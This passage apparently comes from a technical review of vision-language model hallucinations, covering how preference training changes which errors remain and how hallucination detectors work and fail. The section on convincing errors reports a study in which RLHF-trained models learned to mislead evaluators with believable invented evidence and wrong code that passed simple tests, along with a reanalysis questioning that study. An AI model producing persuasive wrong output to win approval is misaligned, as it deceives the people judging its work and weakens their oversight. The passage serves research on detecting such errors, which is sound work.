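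Even where naming fewer objects is a good trade, it is not evidence of better vision. A user who wants fewer doubtful details can get some of the same benefit by asking the starting model for a brief description. The improvement that remains at equal recall is better evidence that training taught the model more than to name fewer objects. RLAIF-V has the largest such improvement, and it is also the only one of Lee's four models that clearly came to rely more on the image.

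Leaving an object out also hides the model's uncertainty. A phrase like "possibly a handbag" would show the reader what to check, but an omission gives no warning, and a detector that scores the words in an answer cannot flag a missing object. *ClaimDiff-RL* penalises such hedges when the image is clear or when a caption uses too many, because a model could otherwise hedge everything to avoid errors.

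## Are the errors that remain harder to spot?

The hallucinations that remain after preference training are probably harder to spot, on average, than those it removed, but most of the evidence is indirect. The closest test on a VLM used reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers rather than preferred ones. A well-known experiment with human evaluators used text-only models, and a later reanalysis found serious faults in it. The most detailed results on detectors compare different VLMs, not the same VLM before and after preference training.

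### Three meanings of "harder"

An error can be hard to train away, hard for a person to notice or hard for a detector to flag, and one of these does not imply the others. Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2025), in *DASH*, searched a web-scale collection for images in which a VLM wrongly answers that a given object is present. They found about 950,000, in more than 19,000 groups of similar pictures. PaliGemma, a small VLM from Google, answered that there was a leopard in pictures of beads. Many of the images also caused the same mistake in seven other VLMs, including the much larger Qwen2-VL-72B, so a better model does not necessarily remove such errors. But a person can see at a glance that beads are not a leopard. An object detector could also flag these errors, since the search kept only images in which one had not detected the object.

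Training can also lower a detector's success rate even if the detector and each remaining error stay the same. In an invented example, a model makes 200 errors before training and 60 after, and a detector catches 90% of the easy errors and 40% of the hard ones.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Easy errors | 150 | 20 |
| Hard errors | 50 | 40 |
| Errors caught | 155 | 34 |
| Share caught | 77.5% | 57% |
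| Errors missed | 45 | 26 |

The share caught falls because hard errors have gone from a quarter of the total to two thirds. The reader still misses fewer errors, 26 instead of 45. Removing errors cannot increase the number missed, so that number would rise only if training added new hard errors or made existing ones more convincing. In the first case, with 20 easy errors left, hard errors would have to increase from 50 to at least 72.

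AUROC would fall too, although it does not depend on how rare errors are. The overall AUROC is the average of the AUROCs for each kind of error, weighted by how common each kind is among the errors. If the detector's AUROC were 95% on the easy errors and 65% on the hard ones, its overall AUROC would drop from 87.5% to 75%.

### Does training remove the easy errors first?

Qiu, Ning and colleagues (2026) argue in *DA-DPO* that DPO learns too much from pairs of answers that are easy to tell apart. They measured a pair's difficulty by how much better the preferred answer fits the image than the rejected one according to CLIP, and by how much more probable it is according to LLaVA-1.5-7B. A small gap means a hard pair. They trained LLaVA-1.5-7B on 90% of a dataset of 180,000 pairs and tracked its rewards on the other 10%. The rewards for hard pairs stayed below those for easy ones throughout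 training.

This fits the idea that easy distinctions dominate the learning, but there is a simpler explanation. Two answers that differ by one word tend to have a small gap on either measure, and DPO can use only that word to separate their rewards.

Qiu and colleagues also trained the model on one quarter of the data at a time, which gives a better idea of what each kind of pair teaches. The table shows the percentage of Object HalBench descriptions that included an invented object, which was 54.7% for the starting model.

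| Training pairs | Sorted by CLIP | Sorted by LLaVA-1.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Hardest quarter | 41.3 | 46.7 |
| Second quarter | 43.0 | 42.3 |
| Third quarter | 51.0 | 48.3 |
| Easiest quarter | 52.7 | 46.3 |

When CLIP sorted the pairs by difficulty, training on the hard ones reduced the hallucination rate far more than training on the easy ones, which hardly reduced it. When LLaVA-1.5-7B sorted them, there was no clear trend. Qiu and colleagues suspect that the hardest quarter contains faulty pairs, such as ones whose "rejected" answer is correct.

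Their own method multiplies the margin in the DPO loss by a factor that ranges from 1 for the hardest pairs to 2 for the easiest. A factor of 2 doubles an easy pair's first updates, but they shrink faster as the margin grows and are smaller than in plain DPO once it passes about 0.9. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, plain DPO lowered the AMBER hallucination rate only from 36.4% to 35.7%, while the weighted version lowered it to 28.0%. On Object HalBench, the rate was 43.3% with plain DPO, 39.7% with the weighted version, and 42.7% when the easiest half of the pairs was deleted instead.

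Pairs that are easy by CLIP's measure can take up much of the training while adding little. But people may immediately notice the error in a pair that CLIP rates as hard, so these results do not show whether the remaining errors are hard for people to spot.

Few studies count each type of error before and after training, but HSA-DPO's small gains on actions and relations suggest that errors of those types make up a larger share of those that remain. These gains don't show whether the remaining errors are harder to notice.

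### Obvious and elusive errors

*Steering the Verifiability of Multimodal AI Hallucinations* (Pang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested which errors people notice. Volunteers had 15 seconds to find the wrong word in a short statement about an image, though some statements had none. Five people judged each statement. An error counted as obvious if at least four of them found it. It counted as elusive if at most two did, or if three did but the median response took more than 12 seconds.

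In one picture, everyone noticed that the sky was not "cloudless", but only one person in five rejected the claim that a boat was made of wood. The median response time for the boat claim was 2.3 seconds, so most people seem to have accepted it without much checking. In general, the obvious errors concerned whole objects or the overall scene, while the elusive ones concerned materials, other fine attributes and local relations.

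That pattern was much weaker in a larger dataset from some of the same researchers. In *More Powerful, Less Verifiable?*, Pang, Ye and colleagues (2026) sorted the dataset's errors into six content types and found very similar proportions of each type among the obvious and the elusive errors. A shift from object errors to attribute errors would therefore not by itself show that a model's errors had become harder to notice.

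They used the dataset to train three VLMs with DAPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm. Each model writes several answers to each question, and DAPO makes the correct ones more likely and the wrong ones less likely. This is not preference training, because the reward depends only on whether an answer matches a reference, but each model can still be compared before and after training. The table gives the percentage of questions each model answered wrongly, with the relative fall in brackets.

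| Model | Questions with obvious errors | Questions with elusive errors |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 49.6 → 23.4 (53%) | 72.1 → 55.5 (23%) |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 34.0 → 17.4 (49%) | 62.1 → 41.1 (34%) |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B | 46.6 → 19.4 (58%) | 67.3 → 43.2 (36%) |

The falls in obvious and elusive errors are closer when measured in percentage points, and for Qwen2.5-VL-7B elusive errors fell further. But the mix of remaining errors depends on the relative falls, which were larger for obvious errors in all three models. If the test questions had the same mix as the whole dataset, elusive errors rose from about half of each model's mistakes to about 60%, a much smaller shift than in the invented example.

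These questions test whether a model can answer correctly about errors that people find easy or hard. Pang and colleagues also tested whether people could spot errors in a model's own descriptions. They had LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B describe the same images before and after DAPO training, then picked out hallucinated sentences from both versions. Ten participants judged 100 of these sentences per version without knowing which version had written them. Participants caught 70% of the hallucinations from before training and 60% of those from after it, and took slightly longer on the later ones (an average of 13.2 seconds, compared with 12.4).

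The difference could be due to chance, because with only 100 sentences from each version, its standard error could be as high as 7 points. The detection rates cover only hallucinated sentences, so participants may have become less willing to reject sentences in general. The researchers also had to find the errors themselves first, so the errors that are hardest to spot may be missing from both samples.

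If the drop in detection is real, people may now miss more errors in total, unlike in the hypothetical example. DAPO barely reduced the share of this model's MSCOCO captions that included an invented object, from 29.6% to 28.8%. If people missed 30% of those errors before training and 40% after, the share of captions with an unnoticed error would have risen from about 9% to nearly 12%. This estimate is rough because the two sets of figures come from separate tests and the participants also saw errors other than invented objects.

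A different reward can reverse the effect. Pang and colleagues trained another version, DAPO-V, with a larger penalty for wrong answers to questions that people also tended to get wrong. The extra penalty is proportional to the share of people who missed the error. People caught 77% of DAPO-V's hallucinations, more than before any training. It also answered 65% of the elusive questions correctly, compared with 57% after ordinary DAPO and 33% before training.

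### Can training make errors more convincing?

Training might also change how a model words its errors. If people reward answers that seem right, a convincing wrong answer can get as much reward as a correct one.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this on text-only models. One model answered questions about long stories and argued for its answers. Thirty-five people had three minutes to judge each answer, with the story in front of them. Another model wrote short programs, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge each one. The story model was trained with two different reward models, one based on judgements of similar arguments and the other on general preferences from a public chatbot site. The programming model was rewarded for passing the two simplest tests, because people mostly wrote simple tests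 when they checked code.

| Task and reward | Human judgements that were wrong | Wrong outputs that people accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, specific reward model | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Stories, general reward model | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, simple tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models became barely more accurate, but people approved of their output more often. The last column includes only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the increase there reflects more convincing wrong answers rather than a change in the mix of questions.

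The evaluators' comments suggest why. The trained story model invented more believable evidence and contradicted itself less. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the evaluators' tests even when it was wrong. Evaluators used the full three minutes for both versions of the story model and spent slightly longer on the trained programming model than on the earlier version, so they had not become less careful.

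A later reanalysis casts doubt on the cause. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the training code had cut the stories to fewer than 500 tokens, though most were thousands of tokens long. GPT-4o rated 86 to 88% of the questions as unanswerable from the shortened text, so the model could do little better than guess. The reward models received none of the story text, so they could favour only answers that sounded right.

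Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model, but gave both models the full stories, replaced Llama 2 with the newer Llama 3.1 and made a few smaller changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original set-up it had fallen slightly as the reward rose. When they shortened the stories again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance, and the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return. So the original result depended on more than the missing text, perhaps on the older model.

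They found a milder version of the issue in the programming task. The code had cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, and a 384-token limit on answers may have encouraged dense programs that were hard to read.

The reanalysis did not repeat the human study, so it is unknown whether people would easily catch the 28% of answers that were still wrong in the corrected run. The 2024 figures still show that a model's errors can become harder for people to catch after RLHF, but they are weak evidence that they normally do.

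The effect may be weaker for images. A person can take in most pictures in seconds, while the stories averaged about 5,000 tokens. Captions also don't usually include arguments for their claims. Methods such as RLHF-V and RLAIF-V train on corrections or on checks of separate claims, so an answer is less likely to be preferred for sounding good.

But people who judge VLM answers miss some kinds of errors too. If most annotators accept the wooden boat, training will not discourage it and may even reward it if it makes the description seem more detailed.

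Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on correctness, and when those models were wrong, they misled people far less often. DAPO also rewards correctness, so the drop in detection that Pang and colleagues observed more likely came from a change in which errors remained than from a more persuasive style.

### How well do judges detect different models' errors?

The same question applies to detectors, and *HalDec-Bench* (Saito, Shinoda and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed results. It has about 104,000 sentences that people labelled as correct or incorrect. About 93,000 come from image descriptions by ten VLMs, and the rest from a separate test with image generators. The benchmark leaves out sentences that annotators marked "unknown". The detectors are all judges that see the image and one sentence at a time. Most are VLMs that score the sentence from 0 to 100.

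The table shows the AUROC of three judges on descriptions from eight of the VLMs. ShareGPT is an open captioning model from 2023 with 7 billion parameters.

| Model that wrote the descriptions | Incorrect sentences | GPT-5 as judge | Gemini 3 Pro as judge | Llama 4 (400B) as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShareGPT | 26.6% | 85.4 | 85.2 | 81.1 |
| LLaVA-NeXT (72B) | 19.1% | 86.0 | 86.2 | 80.9 |
| Llama 4 (109B) | 14.8% | 78.4 | 83.0 | 64.7 |
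| Qwen (7B) | 11.2% | 85.3 | 86.2 | 79.0 |
| CogVLM2 (19B) | 8.5% | 85.5 | 87.4 | 81.3 |
| GPT-4o | 8.2% | 72.3 | 80.7 | 71.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 7.6% | 60.4 | 54.2 | 53.0 |
| GPT-5 | 6.5% | 69.8 | 75.8 | 65.1 |

The paper's main text gives Gemini 3 Pro's error rate as 6.5%, the same as GPT-5's, but the supplement's detailed statistics give it as 7.6%.

Saito and colleagues conclude that stronger models make errors that are harder to detect. When GPT-5 judges descriptions, its AUROC is 85.4% on ShareGPT's, 69.8% on its own and 60.4% on Gemini 3 Pro's. However, this compares different models rather than one model before and after preference training, and their size, training data and style of description could all affect how easy their errors are to detect. The sets of images also differ, since most of the models described about 2,000 images but GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro described only about 500.

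A low error rate does not by itself make the errors hard to detect. CogVLM2 and GPT-4o make mistakes about equally often, but GPT-5 detects them with an AUROC of 85.5% in CogVLM2's sentences and 72.3% in GPT-4o's. GPT-5 judges ShareGPT's sentences as well as CogVLM2's, although ShareGPT makes three times as many errors. So even if preference training cuts a model's error rate by two thirds, a judge's AUROC need not fall.

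The benchmark has only about 145 incorrect sentences from GPT-5 and 190 from Gemini 3 Pro, but the gaps are too large to be due to chance, since the sampling error on GPT-5's AUROC for those two models is about ±5 points.

Faulty labels could explain some of the drop. When the researchers rechecked 539 sentences, 97% of the annotations were right. If half of the other 3% were correct sentences labelled as incorrect, they would make up about 6% of ShareGPT's recorded errors but 23% of GPT-5's. That would account for about 4 points of the 16-point gap between the two. The true figure may be lower, because the researchers reviewed possible errors more carefully than other sentences.

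Judges also tend to score their own writing leniently, which widens some of the gaps. GPT-4o's AUROC was 58.2% on its own descriptions, while Gemini 3 Pro's was 80.7% on the same ones. GPT-4o also gave its own incorrect sentences higher scores than it gave Llama 4's. With Gemini 3 Pro as the judge, the gap between ShareGPT's descriptions and GPT-5's shrinks from 16 points to 9. The gap disappears with Google's Gemma 3 (27B), a weaker judge overall, whose AUROC was 67.6% on ShareGPT's descriptions and 69.6% on GPT-5's. Gemini 3 Pro's errors were hard for every judge to spot, including those from other companies, and the best AUROC on them was 62.2%.

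The test with image generators avoids differences in writing style because all five generators received the same prompts. Annotators checked whether each sentence of a prompt matched the resulting picture. GPT-5's AUROC as a judge was 84.9% for Stable Diffusion 3.5 but only 67.4% to 72.0% for four newer generators from OpenAI and Google, so the mismatches must have been harder to detect in the newer generators' pictures. This supports the idea that more capable models make subtler errors, although the models tested draw pictures rather than describe them.

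### What do judges overlook?

Saito and colleagues sort the errors into categories such as objects, attributes, numbers, relations and direction (the way something faces). For many of the VLMs, attributes such as colour and texture were the most common kind of error. The judges did worst on direction and number, giving relatively high scores to sentences with those errors. CHAIR and AMBER's description test don't measure either kind. Preference training that removed mainly invented objects would therefore improve the usual benchmark scores, but a larger share of the remaining errors would be ones that judges tend to miss.

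Judges also gave higher scores to sentences from the beginning of a description, whether or not those sentences were correct, even though the judges saw each sentence on its own. A higher score is often justified, because opening sentences are usually general and contain fewer errors than the second to fourth sentences. But scoring them higher also makes an error in an opening sentence easier to miss. If preference training shifted errors towards the start of a description, a judge's AUROC could fall even if the errors were no subtler.

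Plausible wording may help make the remaining errors harder to spot. The researchers paired each sentence with a random image and measured the probability Llama 4 assigned to the sentence. Incorrect sentences had higher probabilities than correct ones, and the pattern was similar with the right image. The language prior could explain this, because a judge trained on much the same text as the VLM it checks would assign high probability to the same kinds of sentences. Llama 4 still did well as a judge of ShareGPT and LLaVA-NeXT, so it doesn't rely on plausibility alone.

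Errors that researchers insert are easier to detect than real ones. GPT-5-mini's AUROC was 94.6% on FOIL, an older dataset with errors inserted by rule, but 81.5% on ShareGPT's descriptions and 69.7% on GPT-4o's. A detector's score on artificial errors is therefore a poor predictor of how well it will find the errors a trained model still makes.

Averaging several judgements helps a little. Averaging over ten sampled lines of reasoning instead of using one raised the smaller Llama 4 model's AUROC on GPT-4o's descriptions from 71.1% to 75.0%. Combining this model with another judge added less than 2 points on Gemini 3 Pro's descriptions. Judges are also poor at finding the exact mistake. Even when told that a sentence contained an error, the larger Llama 4 model marked the right words only about 24% of the time.

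A judge with a modest AUROC can still be useful. Without the extra reasoning, the smaller Llama 4 model's AUROC on GPT-4o's sentences was 67.8%, but among the fifth of sentences it scored highest, 5.0% were incorrect, compared with 8.2% overall.

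## How do hallucination detectors work, and what do they respond to?

The judges in the last section compared an image with a sentence. Most other detectors use signals from the VLM that wrote the sentence, such as its word probabilities or its internal activations. These signals also respond to things other than hallucination, especially how late in the caption a word appears. On a common test with six VLMs, a detector that used only a word's position did almost as well as the best of seven published methods.

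The evidence on VLMs here comes from comparisons of different released models. None of it compares a model before and after preference training.

### Probabilities of single words

The cheapest detector checks how probable the VLM's chosen word was. Researchers usually take the negative logarithm:

score = −log *p*(word | image, question, answer so far)

A word with a probability of 0.9 scores 0.11, and one with a probability of 0.2 scores 1.61. Entropy uses the whole distribution instead of the chosen word alone:

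entropy = −Σ *p*(*w*) · log *p*(*w*)

The sum runs over every word *w* in the vocabulary. Entropy is close to 0 when one word has nearly all the probability, and it grows as the probability spreads over more words. Both scores need only the output probabilities from the run that produced the answer.

*Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) notes that such scores mix uncertainty about meaning with uncertainty about wording. For a picture of a sofa, a model might give "sofa" and "couch" a probability of 0.5 each. The entropy is then 0.69, the same as if the model had split the probability evenly between "sofa" and "bed", even though "sofa" and "couch" mean the same thing.

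### Agreement among repeated answers

Semantic entropy, which Farquhar and colleagues developed for text-only models, compares meanings instead of words. The model answers the same question several times with random sampling. A separate language model then checks whether each answer implies another, and two answers go into the same cluster if each implies the other. The last step is to compute the entropy of the clusters, for which *HalluScan* (2026) gives a simple formula:

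*p*ₖ = answers in cluster *k* ÷ all answers

semantic entropy = −Σ *p*ₖ · log *p*ₖ

If a VLM answers "What is on the stove?" ten times, six answers might name a kettle in various wordings, three a saucepan and one a toaster. The cluster shares are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, so the semantic entropy is 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23, or 0.90. It would be 0 if all ten answers named a kettle, in any wording, and log 10, or 2.30, if they all named different things. *HalluScan* divides the entropy by this maximum, which gives 0.39 for the example.

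This version counts answers, so it works even on a model that returns only text (*ShED-HD*, 2025). It also needs no labels and no detector training (*OpenHalDet*, 2026). The drawback is the computation needed to generate the extra answers, which *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) tries to reduce with a Bayesian estimate of the entropy.

Long captions are also hard to cluster. Each usually includes a detail that the others lack, so two captions rarely imply each other and each may form its own cluster. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026), a study of text-only models, instead scores one claim at a time. It draws 25 further answers, sorts them by whether they imply the claim, contradict it or do neither, and computes the entropy of the three proportions.

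That score could miss many invented objects if researchers applied it to captions. If one of the 25 new captions mentioned a bench and the other 24 did not, the entropy would be only 0.17 out of a possible 1.10, even though the lack of support is a good reason to doubt the bench. If all 25 captions denied the bench was there, the entropy would be 0, the same as if all 25 confirmed it. Counting the captions that support the claim would avoid this problem.

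Measuring agreement between a model's answers cannot reveal an error that the model makes every time. The seventh dwarf in the example from Ren and colleagues could be such an error, since the model writes "seven" with or without the picture. In their survey, Chen and colleagues describe a method for VLMs called VL-Uncertainty, which rephrases the question and blurs the image between runs. But an answer that does not depend on the image would probably stay the same when the image is blurred.

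### Attention to the image

An attention head is a part of the model that combines information from different positions in the input. For each new word, it spreads a total weight of 1 over the image patches, the question and the caption so far. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Devils in Middle Layers of Large Vision-Language Models*, add up the weight on the image. Their score, the summed visual attention ratio (SVAR), is

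SVAR = Σ over layers 5 to 18 of the average weight that a head gives to all image patches together

If the average head in each of these 14 layers gave 20% of its attention weight to the image, SVAR would be 2.8. Jiang and colleagues chose these layers because object words seem to collect visual information there. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, real objects tended to have a higher SVAR than invented ones, with an AUROC of about 74%.

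The prelim attention score (PAS) is the total attention weight a model places on the caption words it has already written. More weight on those words leaves less for the image, so a high PAS suggests a hallucination.

Neither total depends on where in the image the attention falls. Some patches, known as attention sinks, attract a lot of weight without providing useful evidence. Nguyen, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Global Scores*, therefore measure how scattered the attention is. In each layer, they keep the tenth of the patches with the most weight, group neighbouring ones and discard very small groups. The score is

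dispersion = (1 − *m*) · *H*

where *m* is the weight on the remaining groups, and *H* is the entropy of the weight over the other nine tenths of the patches, scaled from 0 to 1. A word with 60% of its weight on one compact region and an *H* of 0.9 would score 0.36. With only 20% on such a region, it would score 0.72.

### Similarity between words and patches

The model's vectors for a word and for an image patch should be similar if the patch shows the object. The usual measure is cosine similarity:

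similarity = (*a* · *b*) ÷ (|*a*| |*b*|)

It is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. Contextual Lens finds the patch most similar to the word and subtracts that similarity from 1. GLSim combines two similarities:

score = 1 − [*w* · global + (1 − *w*) · local]

The local part is the word's average similarity to a few image patches that seem to show the object, and the global part is the word's similarity to the last token of the prompt. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, the local part uses 32 patches and *w* is 0.6.

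Internal confidence uses a method called the logit lens. The last step of a language model turns a vector into probabilities for words. The logit lens applies that step to the vector for each image patch in every layer. The score is 1 minus the highest probability found for the object across all patches and layers. If the highest probability for "bench" is 2%, its score is 0.98. The patches come before the caption in the model's input, so the score for "bench" is the same wherever the word appears in the caption.

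### Probes and judges

A probe learns from labelled examples which internal signals accompany a hallucination. Jiang and colleagues trained a small network on the image attention of every head in layers 5 to 18, which raised AUROC from about 74% to 90%. Nguyen, Ho and colleagues trained classifiers on dispersion and word–patch similarity in every layer. *Semantic Entropy Probes* trains a probe to predict semantic entropy from a single run, so its labels come from the model's repeated answers rather than from people.

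An outside judge needs no access to the VLM that wrote the answer. Chen and colleagues' survey covers several designs. FaithScore splits an answer into small facts and uses a second model to check each one against the image. M-HalDetect is a VLM trained on human labels for parts of sentences. Image2Text2Image generates a new picture from the caption and compares it with the original. This comparison can show that a caption is poor but not which word is wrong.

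| Kind of detector | Signal it uses | Extra runs | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word probability, entropy | Output probabilities | None | None |
| Semantic entropy | Answers only | Often 10 or more, plus an entailment model | None |
| Attention, similarity | Model internals | None | A few, to choose layers |
| Probe | Model internals, sometimes with probabilities | None | Usually many |
| Outside judge | Image and answer | One or more runs of another model | None, or many to train the judge |

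The best settings for attention and similarity methods differ between models, and finding them takes some labelled images, even though developers often describe these methods as training-free. SVAR, for example, works best with layers 5 to 18 on LLaVA-1.5 and layers 1 to 10 on InternVL2.

### A detector that only counts tokens

In *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) at Princeton tested what these signals respond to. They had six open VLMs describe 5,000 MSCOCO photographs in detail, used CHAIR to label the objects, and scored the first mention of each object with seven detectors. All seven use signals from the run that generated the caption, so the test leaves out repeated sampling, trained probes and judges.

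They also tested a baseline that uses neither the image nor the meaning of the caption. It scores a word by its position, counted in tokens from the start of the caption. A second version divides that position by the caption's length. The table gives AUROC in percent.

| | LLaVA-1.5-7B | LLaVA-1.5-13B | InstructBLIP-7B | InternVL2-8B | Qwen3-VL-8B | Gemma 4 E4B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
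| Word probability | 72.4 | 72.2 | 81.1 | 64.3 | 66.5 | 65.4 | 70.3 |
| Entropy | 73.4 | 73.6 | 82.5 | 65.8 | 68.5 | 67.3 | 71.9 |
| Internal confidence | 78.6 | 74.8 | 88.1 | 77.1 | 69.1 | 69.8 | 76.2 |
| Contextual Lens | 79.3 | 82.3 | 86.7 | 69.6 | 67.4 | 53.9 | 73.2 |
| GLSim | 83.5 | 82.8 | 86.3 | 79.2 | 64.7 | 80.2 | 79.5 |
| SVAR | 81.1 | 81.4 | 88.7 | 81.0 | 79.3 | 76.2 | 81.3 |
| PAS | 84.0 | 83.4 | 89.1 | 78.8 | 77.1 | 74.9 | 81.2 |
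| Position | 83.4 | 83.2 | 88.5 | 77.0 | 73.9 | 72.2 | 79.7 |
| Position ÷ length | 84.7 | 84.6 | 88.7 | 77.8 | 74.2 | 72.7 | 80.5 |

SVAR, the best detector on average, scores less than one point higher than a baseline that divides a word's position in the caption by the caption's length. On both LLaVA models, this baseline beats all seven detectors. It cannot flag a word while the model is still writing, because the caption's length is not yet known. Using the word's position alone avoids this problem and works nearly as well.

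An object's position in the answer helps detectors because invented objects tend to come late, as Rohrbach and colleagues found in 2018. VLMs usually start with large, obvious objects and move on to small ones that are harder to recognise. The image may also influence the output less as the answer grows. Ren and colleagues found that the output probabilities with and without the image tend to become more alike later in an answer, although the trend is uneven.

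The baseline is weaker outside MSCOCO. On 5,000 photographs from Objects365, another labelled collection, position divided by length averaged 66.5%, compared with 71.4% for GLSim, the best detector there. On Qwen3-VL, the baseline scored 57.0% and SVAR scored 71.5%. So these detectors do not depend on position alone, but a high AUROC on MSCOCO is weak evidence that a detector can recognise unsupported objects.

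### Moving a word to an earlier position

A detector could flag the same errors that an object's position in the caption predicts without depending on position. To test for this dependence, Chen, Yang and colleagues took objects from the fifth sentence of a caption or later and deleted all the sentences before them. This moves the object earlier but also removes information. In a second version, they replaced the earlier sentences with neutral ones of similar length, such as "The overall composition of the image is quite balanced." This removes most of the information but keeps the object in about the same position.

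If a detector depends on position, its score should fall when the earlier sentences are removed but hardly change when they are replaced with neutral ones. The share of the fall due to position is what remains after subtracting the effect of the neutral text. On LLaVA-1.5-13B, this share was about 20% for Contextual Lens, 67% for GLSim, 93% for SVAR and 98% for PAS. Internal confidence did not change, as expected from its formula.

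Word probability moved in the opposite direction. Without the earlier sentences, an object became less predictable, so it appeared more likely to be a hallucination. Position accounted for about 46% of that increase. Entropy seemed to depend more on the information lost with those sentences than on position.

Arithmetic may explain part of the result for SVAR and PAS. LLaVA-1.5 divides an image into 576 patches. If an attention head spread its weight evenly over the patches, a 20-token question and the caption so far, the image would get 95% of the weight after 10 caption tokens and 83% after 100. The caption's share, which PAS measures, would rise from 2% to 14%. Real attention is far from even, but the example shows that both scores can drift towards "hallucinated" as a caption grows, whatever the next word is.

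The dependence on position was smaller in Qwen3-VL, InternVL2 and Gemma 4. The same formula can therefore measure different things in different models.

### Does the detector use the image?

Chen, Yang and colleagues next replaced each photograph with a plain grey image but kept the original caption and labels. A detector that relies on visual evidence should then do no better than chance. On LLaVA-1.5-13B, word probability, entropy and internal confidence fell to chance or below, while Contextual Lens and GLSim stayed slightly above chance. SVAR and PAS performed almost as well as before, although SVAR is supposed to measure attention to the image.

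The result was similar for the smaller LLaVA model and InstructBLIP, but not for every newer model. Without the image, SVAR performed worse on Qwen3-VL and Gemma 4, and PAS performed worse on InternVL2. But SVAR depended less on the image on the later Qwen3.5-9B than it did on Qwen3-VL.

They also used the grey image to sort the hallucinations. They counted an error as language-based if the model still predicted the invented object without the photograph, and as image-sensitive if the prediction changed. On LLaVA-1.5-13B's language-based errors, every detector that uses internal signals beat word probability and entropy by 12 to 24 points of AUPRC. On the image-sensitive errors, the probability-based scores matched the best of the internal ones.

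If preference training mainly removes errors that come from the language prior, image-sensitive errors could make up a larger share of those that remain, and detectors based on attention or similarity could lose their advantage. This is an inference from the Princeton results, and nobody has tested it on a preference-trained model and its starting model.

### A prompt that reverses the order

If detectors succeed because obvious objects come first, changing the order should make them fail. Chen, Yang and colleagues asked the VLMs to describe the smallest and least obvious things first and the prominent objects last. They compared the two prompts mainly on objects that appeared in both captions, to keep the set of objects the same.

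With LLaVA-1.5-13B, hallucinations appeared much closer to the start of the caption. The detection performance of the attention scores, SVAR and PAS, fell almost to chance, and position did no better than word probability or entropy. Internal confidence, Contextual Lens and GLSim now did better than the attention scores. The attention scores also performed worse on the newer VLMs, but the drop was smaller.

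The request is realistic, since a blind person might well want to hear first about the small things that are easy to miss. Short answers to questions could cause the same failure, because they leave little room for differences in position.

### Why attention seems to separate real objects from invented ones

Independent work on LLaVA-1.5-7B supports the Princeton result. *HaloProbe* (Zohrabi, Hasani and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the finding that real objects get more image attention than invented ones. Across 5,000 MSCOCO photographs, real objects did get more on average. But among words at the same position in the caption, invented objects usually got as much attention as real ones, or more.

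This is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern in combined data reverses within each group. The table uses hypothetical attention scores to show how it happens. The numbers in brackets are the shares of real or hallucinated objects that appear in each part of the caption.

| | Early in the caption | Late in the caption | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real objects | 3.0 (80%) | 2.0 (20%) | 2.8 |
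| Invented objects | 3.1 (30%) | 2.1 (70%) | 2.4 |

Invented objects get more attention in both parts, yet their average is lower because most of them come late, when all words get less.

Repetition has a similar effect. An object's first mention gets more image attention than later ones, and captions repeat real objects more often than invented ones. When Zohrabi and colleagues compared only first mentions at the same position, the difference in image attention between real and invented objects almost vanished.

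They do not conclude that a detector should ignore position, since it does help to predict errors. Their own detector, HaloProbe, uses two estimates of the probability that an object is real. One, *f*, comes from internal signals, and they balance its training data so that position and repetition alone cannot predict the answer. The other, *g*, comes only from position and repetition. HaloProbe combines them as follows:

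probability that the object is real = *f* · *g* ÷ [*f* · *g* + (1 − *f*) · (1 − *g*)]

For example, *f* might be 0.4, meaning the internal signals are weak evidence of an error. The combined probability of being correct is then 93% early in a caption, where *g* might be 0.95, and 50% late in the caption, where *g* might be 0.6.

Position and repetition within the caption contributed more to HaloProbe's performance than the detailed attention signals did. When Zohrabi and colleagues used HaloProbe to remove or avoid invented objects in LLaVA-1.5's captions, an average of 19.4% of the resulting captions still contained one. This rose to 22.0% without the detailed attention signals and to 36.1% without position and repetition.

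### Combining detectors

Weak detectors can still improve stronger ones if they catch different errors. Chen, Yang and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the detectors' scores for another 5,000 photographs, adding the detectors in groups. On LLaVA-1.5-13B, position alone had an AUPRC of 51%, compared with 23% for guessing. SVAR and PAS added little. Adding Contextual Lens and GLSim raised the AUPRC to 61%, then internal confidence raised it to 66%, and word probability and entropy to 71%. The best single detector, GLSim, had reached 54%. AUROC rose less, from 83% to 89%.

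The combination needs labelled data, so it is a trained probe with at most eight inputs. The useful inputs also vary between models. SVAR and PAS improved substantially on position for Qwen3-VL, InternVL2 and Gemma 4. On Qwen3.5 and InternVL3.5, no other input helped much once the attention and similarity scores were included.

### Why the scores are lower on newer models

LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP date from 2023, and the other three VLMs in the table are newer. All seven detectors do worse on the newer group, by 5 points for SVAR, about 11 for Position (from an average of 85.0% to 74.4%) and 19 for Contextual Lens. This doesn't by itself show that modern training, including preference training, makes hallucinations harder to detect.

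The comparison cannot show that, because the VLMs differ in too many other ways. Only the three older VLMs use the language model Vicuna. Qwen3-VL adapts to the size of each image and writes the longest captions, and InternVL2 uses a language model to connect its image encoder to the text. The Princeton team did not compare any VLM with its own checkpoint from before preference training.

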